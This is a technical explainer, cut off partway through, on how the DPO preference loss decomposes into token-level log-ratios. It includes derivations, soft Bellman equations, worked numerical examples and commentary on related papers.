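# How Direct Preference Optimisation Splits a Preference Between Two Responses into Token-Level Terms

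## Preferences, reference models and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. DPO skips the reward model and needs only the probabilities that two language models assign to the responses. It adjusts one of the two models by ordinary gradient descent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple, even though they performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

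The original derivation of the DPO loss treats each response as a single unit. Since language models generate responses one token at a time, the loss can be rewritten with simple algebra as an expression with one term per token. Whether each term is meaningful on its own, and whether the expression should include other terms, depends on the assumptions made about rewards.

### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

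A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The network takes a prefix, which is the prompt plus any part of the response so far, and outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The system draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response.

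Write $x$ for the prompt, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for the response and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short response the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each conditional on everything before it, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. This product is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent.

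The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. DPO uses two policies. It trains $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable weights. The other policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the reference model, a frozen network that is usually a copy of $\pi_\theta$ made before training.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

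The training data consist of preference pairs. Each contains a prompt and two responses to it, $y_w$ (the winner) and $y_l$ (the loser), which a person or another model has compared. The data contain no scores, only the verdict. To get from verdicts to something a loss can use, DPO borrows a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference:

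$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 0.5. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 0.881.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as rewards of 101 and 100. DPO relies on the fact that adding the same amount to both rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, even if that amount differs from prompt to prompt.

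### KL divergence in both directions

The other ingredient is a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. It is also lopsided, because the average runs under whichever distribution comes first. Suppose that after some prefix only two tokens are possible, and that the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL, which averages under the policy, is

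$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.193$$

and the forward KL, which averages under the reference model, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.223$$

The two figures are close here, but the gap widens as the policy gives one token less probability. At policy probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the reverse KL is 0.637 and the forward KL is 1.614. As the second token's probability approaches zero, the reverse KL levels off at 0.693, but the forward KL grows without limit. This is because the forward KL is averaged using the reference model's probabilities, which still give that token a weight of one half.

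### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective as standard RLHF. The policy should earn a high reward on average, less a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is a reverse KL divergence over whole responses. The objective includes this penalty because a reward fitted to human judgements is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy, and a policy trained without the penalty will over-optimise that proxy.

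The objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt, write the KL divergence out as an average and divide through by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale them so that they sum to one:

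$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is called the partition function. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

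For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, "Yes." with reference probability 0.2 and "No." with 0.8. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The exponential factors are $e^2=7.389$ and $1$, so $Z=0.2\times7.389+0.8=2.278$, and the optimal policy assigns probability 0.649 to "Yes." and 0.351 to "No." With a weaker penalty ($\beta=0.1$), the probability of "Yes." would be 0.9998. With a stronger one ($\beta=5$), it would be 0.234, only slightly above its reference probability.

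As a recipe for training, the formula is useless. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens. The step that makes DPO possible is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward, in other words, equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of its own optimal policy to the reference model, plus an amount that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with each sign and drops out:

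$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, the log-ratio is $\log(0.649/0.2)=1.177$ for "Yes." and $\log(0.351/0.8)=-0.823$ for "No.". The difference is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta=0.5$ recovers the true reward gap of 1, and therefore the preference probability of 0.731, without using the rewards directly.

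What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and choose the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable. This is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where $h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model for one response.

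When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, the preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The loss falls as the winner's log-ratio rises above the loser's. This can happen even if both responses become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Splitting the log-ratio into tokens

Both models factorise a response in the same way, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It follows that

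$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each term on the right is a token log-ratio. The three-token response from before has policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. If the reference model's probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the token log-ratios are 0.223, −0.223 and 0.405. They sum to 0.405, which is also $\log(0.18/0.12)$, the log-ratio of the complete response. Substituting such sums into the DPO loss does not change its value.

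The algebra does not justify reading the second token's −0.223 as a penalty for a bad word. The split holds for any two language models, including an untrained pair, so it cannot by itself carry information about reward. The derivation above uses one reward per response, and the loss depends on the token terms only through their totals.

Suppose that each response in the yes-or-no example is two tokens long, a word and then a full stop, and that the full stop is certain once the word is there. The word then gets all of the log-ratio of 1.177 for "Yes.", and the full stop gets zero. But the rater judged a finished response, so one could reasonably record the whole reward of 1 at the final token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that classical RLHF does this. The token log-ratio is then zero at the only token with a reward. Recording the reward on "Yes" instead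 does not produce a match either, because $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.588 rather than 1.

Preference data can't show which accounting is right, because both give the response the same total. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule, which allows any function of the prefix to be used to change each token's reward by the function's value after the token minus its value before. Summed over a response, these changes cancel except for the function's values at the start and end. If the function is zero for finished responses, the totals for both responses in a pair shift by the same amount, which the prompt determines, so no preference probability changes.

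Later papers sometimes present the decomposition of the log-ratio alongside an interpretation of its terms as rewards. *Se-DPO* (2026) states that the log-ratio decomposes because generation is autoregressive, and in the next sentence, citing Rafailov and colleagues (2024), that DPO implicitly learns a token-level reward. The decomposition needs only the chain rule, but the claim about rewards needs a model of how rewards attach to tokens. *TokenRatio* (2026) goes further and applies a Bradley-Terry model at every step, comparing the two responses' prefixes position by position. This is a new assumption about preferences that the response-level model does not imply.

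### Text generation as a decision process

Defining a reward for each token requires a setting in which tokens are choices. Reinforcement learning provides one in the Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of states in which an agent picks actions, collects rewards and moves to new states. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prefix $(x,y_{<t})$ and the action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$. The new state is the old prefix with the token appended, so each action has only one possible outcome, whereas the same action in steering a robot may have several. The process starts at the prompt and stops at the end-of-response token. DPO's original derivation instead treats the entire response as one action. This makes the task a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees one situation, makes one choice and receives one reward.

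Let $R(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward for choosing token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$. Three quantities describe how good a prefix or a token is under a policy $\pi$. The Q-value is the average total reward from choosing a given token now and letting $\pi$ write the rest:

$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T}R(s_k,a_k)\;\Big|\;s_t,a_t\right]$$

The value is the average total reward still to come from the prefix if $\pi$ also chooses the next token, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

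$$V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[Q_\pi(s_t,a)\big],\qquad A_\pi(s_t,a_t)=Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)-V_\pi(s_t)$$

These definitions count a reward at the hundredth token as fully as one at the first. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, set the discount factor to 1, which removes the discount. And because appending a token has only one outcome, Q-values and values are tied together without any averaging over next states:

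$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+V_\pi(s_{t+1})$$

with the value of a finished response equal to zero. This is a form of the Bellman equation.

In the yes-or-no example, the Q-value at the prompt is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", regardless of where in the response the reward is recorded. If the reference model chooses, the value of the prompt is $0.2\times1+0.8\times0=0.2$, so the advantage is 0.8 for "Yes" and −0.2 for "No". These advantages average to zero when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, as any policy's advantages do under that policy. If the optimal policy chooses, the value of the prompt rises to 0.649 and the advantage of "Yes" shrinks to 0.351. A token's advantage therefore depends on the policy that chooses the token and writes what follows.

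Two papers from April 2024 used this decision process to derive the token terms separately. The preference formula of Rafailov and colleagues has token log-ratios but no KL term, while that of Zeng and colleagues also includes a forward KL divergence at every token.

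## Deriving the preference probability from token log-ratios alone

Rafailov and colleagues start with a reward for every token and derive the same loss as the whole-response derivation. Their derivation is longer, but it also gives an equation for each token's log-ratio, which the whole-response derivation cannot provide.

### Preferences over summed token rewards

The derivation assumes that the reward of a response is the sum of the rewards of its tokens. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

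$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}R(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}R(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right)$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the two responses. Both start from the same prompt and finish with the end-of-response token, after which there is no further reward. The rewards can fall anywhere in between. A response that earns everything at its last token fits the formula, and so does one that earns a little at each word.

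The KL penalty splits by token too. The reverse KL divergence over whole responses is the average log-ratio of the responses that the policy writes, and each of those log-ratios is a sum over tokens. For one prompt, the objective is therefore

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

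Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, write out the next rearrangement in full. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so each term in the sum equals

$$R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\beta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Because the reference model is frozen, $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each token and can be treated as part of the reward. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The task is now to collect reward while keeping entropy high. This is a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem, which has a standard solution.

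### The optimal policy after one prefix

Let $V^*(s)$ be the best average reward, net of the penalty, that any policy can still collect from prefix $s$. This is the soft value of the prefix. Let $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ be what remains available once the policy has committed to the token $a_t$. The two obey a Bellman equation with the reference term inside the reward:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

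The soft value of a finished response is zero. The Q-values and values here include the penalty as well as the reward, whereas those in the previous section summed only the reward.

After prefix $s_t$, the policy has to choose next-token probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\big[Q^*(s_t,a)-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s_t)\big]$$

This is the whole-response problem on a smaller scale, with tokens in place of responses, and the same argument solves it. The best probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$:

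$$\pi^*(a\mid s_t)=\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a)-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The soft value $V^*(s_t)$ makes the token probabilities sum to one, so it equals $\beta$ times the log of a partition function for the prefix. It is also the maximum of the sum above, because under $\pi^*$ the bracket in that sum equals $V^*(s_t)$ for every token, and so does its average.

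Putting the Bellman equation into the formula for $V^*$ gives a version that is easier to interpret:

$$V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\exp\left(\frac{R(s_t,a)+V^*(s_{t+1})}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ with the token $a$ appended. The sum averages the exponentiated values under the reference model, and the logarithm then undoes the exponential. This gives high rewards more weight than an ordinary average would.

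### Solving for the reward and summing

Take the logarithm of the optimal policy, multiply by $\beta$ and substitute the Bellman equation for $Q^*$:

$$\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

Moving terms across gives the reward of a single token:

$$R(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

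The next step is to add this up over the response. For a response of three tokens, the soft values contribute

$$\big[V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_2)\big]+\big[V^*(s_2)-V^*(s_3)\big]+\big[V^*(s_3)-V^*(s_4)\big]=V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_4)$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. The first prefix $s_1$ is the prompt $x$, and the last one is the finished response, with soft value zero. At any length, then,

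$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)=V^*(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did, leaving

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

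Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and taking the negative log-probability of the recorded verdicts gives the DPO loss, unchanged.

The results agree because $V^*(x)$ is $\beta$ times the log of the earlier normalising constant $Z(x)$. Applying the averaging formula for $V^*$ repeatedly, from the last token back to the prompt, gives $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$, where the reward $r(x,y)$ in $Z(x)$ is the sum of the token rewards.

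Section 3.3 of the 2024 paper contains two misprints, neither of which affects the token-level result. In the whole-response solution, the exponent is printed as $r(x,y)$ but should be $r(x,y)/\beta$. In the yes-or-no example, where $\beta=0.5$, omitting the division would give "Yes." an optimal probability of 0.405 instead of 0.649. The reward formula has $-Z(x)$ where it should have $+\beta\log Z(x)$. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward formula correctly and repeats the token-level derivation in a few lines.

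### A worked example

Suppose the reference model starts its answer with "Yes" (probability 0.2) or "No" (0.8). After "Yes" it adds a full stop or an exclamation mark, each with probability 0.5, and after "No" it always adds a full stop. The reward is 1 at the last token of "Yes." and 0 for the other two answers, and $\beta=0.5$.

The calculation runs backwards from the end. After "Yes", the soft value is $0.5\log(0.5e^{2}+0.5)=0.717$. After "No" it is zero. For the prompt it is $0.5\log(0.2\,e^{0.717/0.5}+0.8)=0.247$. These values determine everything else:

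| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Reward | Soft value before | Soft value after | β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.2 | 0.512 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.717 | 0.470 |
| "." after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.717 | 0 | 0.283 |
| "!" after "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.717 | 0 | −0.717 |
| "No" | 0.8 | 0.488 | 0 | 0.247 | 0 | −0.247 |
| "." after "No" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

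The scaled log-ratios add up to 0.753 for "Yes." and −0.247 for "No." Adding the prompt's soft value of 0.247 to each total recovers the true rewards, 1 and 0. The difference between the totals is 1 with or without that addition, so the preference probability is $\sigma(1)=0.731$.

### Where the KL penalty goes

The KL penalty in the objective does not appear as a KL divergence in the final formula, but it is why the formula has the reference model in the denominator of every ratio and the coefficient $\beta$ in front.

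To see why nothing else remains, rearrange the summed equation so that $V^*(x)$ stands alone:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)=V^*(x)$$

The left side is the reward of one response minus that response's share of the penalty. Under the optimal policy, it is the same for every response. In the example, "Yes." gives 1 − 0.753, while "Yes!" and "No." each give 0 + 0.247, so all three equal 0.247. A response with a higher reward therefore has a log-ratio that is higher by the corresponding amount, so differences in log-ratios can replace differences in reward.

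The KL divergence itself is an average over all the responses that the policy might write. Averaging both sides of the last equation under $\pi^*$ shows where that average sits:

$$V^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In the example, the optimal policy's average reward is 0.451. Subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.204 gives the prompt's soft value, 0.247. The divergence is therefore part of the soft value, and it disappears from the preference formula when the two copies of that value cancel.

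### What one token's log-ratio measures

Before the summing, the equation for a single token is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=R(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

A token's scaled log-ratio is its immediate reward plus the change it makes in the soft value, a measure of the reward the response can still receive. In the example, "Yes" has no immediate reward, but its scaled log-ratio is 0.470 because choosing it raises the soft value from 0.247 to 0.717. The exclamation mark also has no immediate reward, and its scaled log-ratio is −0.717 because it lowers the soft value from 0.717 to 0. "Yes" has the same scaled log-ratio in the good answer and in the bad answer "Yes!", because a token's log-ratio depends only on the token and what precedes it.

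Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, studies the case in which the only reward comes at the end of the response. Every log-ratio before the last token is then purely a change in soft value. Zhang also points out a constraint that holds for any policy. Its probabilities must sum to one, and so, after every prefix,

$$\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\left(\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)=1$$

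The log-ratios after a prefix can't all be positive, however good the available tokens are. They rank the tokens against one another but don't indicate whether the prefix itself was promising. Judging that also requires the soft value.

Rafailov and colleagues call the right-hand side of the single-token identity the optimal advantage function, but that name fits only if one changes their definition of $Q^*$. Their Bellman equation includes $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in $Q^*$, so $Q^*-V^*$ equals $\beta\log\pi^*$, which contains no ratio. Zhang leaves the reference term out of $Q^*$ and instead multiplies the exponential in the policy formula by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The soft values and the optimal policy stay the same, but $Q^*-V^*$ becomes the scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This difference is a soft advantage, which differs from the advantage in the previous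 section because its values also account for the KL penalty.

The identity describes the exact optimum. Zhang notes that the theorem applies to a perfect fit, not to whatever network training produces. If $\pi_\theta$ is only half-trained, its log-ratios need not match the rewards on which people based their comparisons.

The identity also requires each token to lead to one known next prefix. This is true of plain text but can fail when a model calls an external tool whose output is random. Suppose the model has only one possible action and the tool then returns either a useful or a useless result. Every policy has a log-ratio of zero for that action, so no log-ratio can reflect the difference in reward between the two results. Zhang also uses a single-action case as a counterexample to the equivalence. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing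 agents, but their derivation covers such agents only if the tool outputs are predictable from what came before.

### Rewards, Q-functions and language models

For a fixed reference model and $\beta$, every token reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function, and every Q-function belongs to exactly one reward function. Rafailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma, and the argument follows the backward calculation of the example. Tokens that end a response have no future, so their rewards fix their Q-values. Those Q-values fix the soft values of the prefixes one step earlier, and so on back to the prompt. In the other direction, a Q-function determines $V^*$ at every prefix, and the reward is then

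$$R(s_t,a_t)=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The proof in the paper's appendix omits the reference term, which is harmless because the term is a fixed number for each token and subtracting it can't make two different reward functions the same. The proof relies on every response ending and no prefix repeating. Prefixes can't repeat because each token makes the text longer, whereas a robot can return to an earlier position. Rafailov and colleagues say that earlier work on the same relationship, in imitation learning and preference-based reinforcement learning, had to discount later rewards.

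The lemma is the basis for the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function". Treating a language model's logits (the inputs to the softmax) as $Q^*$ and applying the softmax with temperature $\beta$ gives exactly the optimal-policy formula. The equation above then gives a reward function for which the model is optimal. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates the claim with the necessary qualification that a language model can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward".

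That reward may be meaningless, since even a network with random weights is the optimal Q-function for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the corresponding reward function may not be smooth or well-behaved. Many different token rewards also fit the same policy, because adding the same number to all the logits after one prefix changes the Q-values but not the probabilities.

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) later derived a similar correspondence from the chain rule of probability. They match each model that predicts one token at a time with one that scores complete sequences, and show that this mapping is a special case of the soft Bellman equation.

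In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim. They argue that ordinary next-token training already leaves a usable reward model inside a language model, and that its reward is the one offline inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the training text. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this claim assumes that the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by experts. The lemma doesn't need that assumption, but it can't show that the reward is any good.

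Preference training ties the reward to human judgements. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any token reward function, there is a policy whose scaled log-ratios, $\beta\log\pi-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, give the same preference probabilities. The proof takes the optimal policy for that reward and applies the telescoping sum. DPO can therefore express any pattern of Bradley-Terry preferences with log-ratios alone, if the network can represent the required policy. How close the learned reward function comes to the intended one depends on the training data.

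The telescoping sum also has a consequence for generating text. Search methods often look a few tokens ahead, add up the rewards and then add an estimate of the value of the prefix they reach. If the rewards include $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the value is $V^*$, the total for a continuation of $K$ tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[R(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_{K+1})=V^*(x)+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)$$

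Searching for the highest total is then the same as searching for the most probable continuation under $\pi^*$, and needs no separate value model. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. On 256 held-out posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate against the preferred human-written summaries by 10 to 15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers see as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward. The initial gain fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, because beam search finds more probable text with any language model.

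### Running sums of log-ratios

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extend the analysis from single tokens to unfinished responses. They wanted a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution without anyone having to label the steps. Define the model's own reward for a complete response as $r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and let $q_t$ be the running sum of scaled log-ratios up to token $t$. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

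$$q_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The average on the right keeps the first $t$ tokens and lets the reference model write the rest.

Yuan and colleagues prove the result by induction from the last token backwards, but it also follows directly. By definition, $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. Split that ratio into the part for the first $t$ tokens and the part for the completion $c$. The first part is the same for every completion and comes out of the average:

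$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r_\theta}{\beta}\right)\right]=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}\sum_{c}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x,y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x,y_{\le t})}$$

The reference probabilities cancel inside the sum, leaving the policy's probabilities for all possible completions, which add up to one. Taking the logarithm of what remains and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$.

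In the worked example, the running sum after "Yes" is 0.470. The model's own rewards for the two possible completions are 0.753 and −0.247. Dividing them by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 4.509 and 0.610, whose average is 2.559, and $0.5\log2.559$ is 0.470. This also equals the soft value after "Yes" minus the soft value of the prompt, as expected from the telescoping sum. Yuan and colleagues call $q_t$ an "exact expectation" of the reward, but the proposition gives the exact log-average-exponential of the two rewards rather than their ordinary average, which is only 0.253.

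The proof doesn't depend on DPO or on how the models were trained. The equation holds for any two language models with matching support, and $r_\theta$ is whatever reward their probabilities imply. Yuan and colleagues emphasise the independence from DPO because it lets them train with other losses, including one that needs only a correct-or-incorrect label for each solution. If $r_\theta$ is a poor guide to which solutions are correct, the running sums will reflect its errors.

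A second proposition shows that $q_t$ lies between the ordinary reference average of $r_\theta$ and its maximum over completions, which are 0.253 and 0.753 here. Yuan and colleagues relate these bounds to two common ways of labelling a step by sampling completions from it. One records the share of completions that reach the right answer, and can underestimate the step's value when the model is weak. The other gives the maximum score if any completion succeeds, and tends to overestimate the value. They suggest that a value in between could be more accurate than either. The bounds alone do not prove this, because a step's true value may lie close to one of them.

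They add that $q_t$ approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. Those limits apply when the reward is fixed, so the policy must change with $\beta$. If both models are fixed instead, changing $\beta$ only multiplies the running sum and both bounds by the same factor.

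## Deriving the version with a KL term at every token

Zeng and colleagues also treat a response's reward as the sum of its token rewards. Their derivation differs from the previous one in its objective. They value each next token as if the reference model would write everything after it.

### An objective for each prefix

Write $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the Q-value, value and advantage under the reference model. Unlike the soft values of the previous section, the reference value $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$ and the other two quantities contain no KL penalty. The objective of Zeng and colleagues is

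$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

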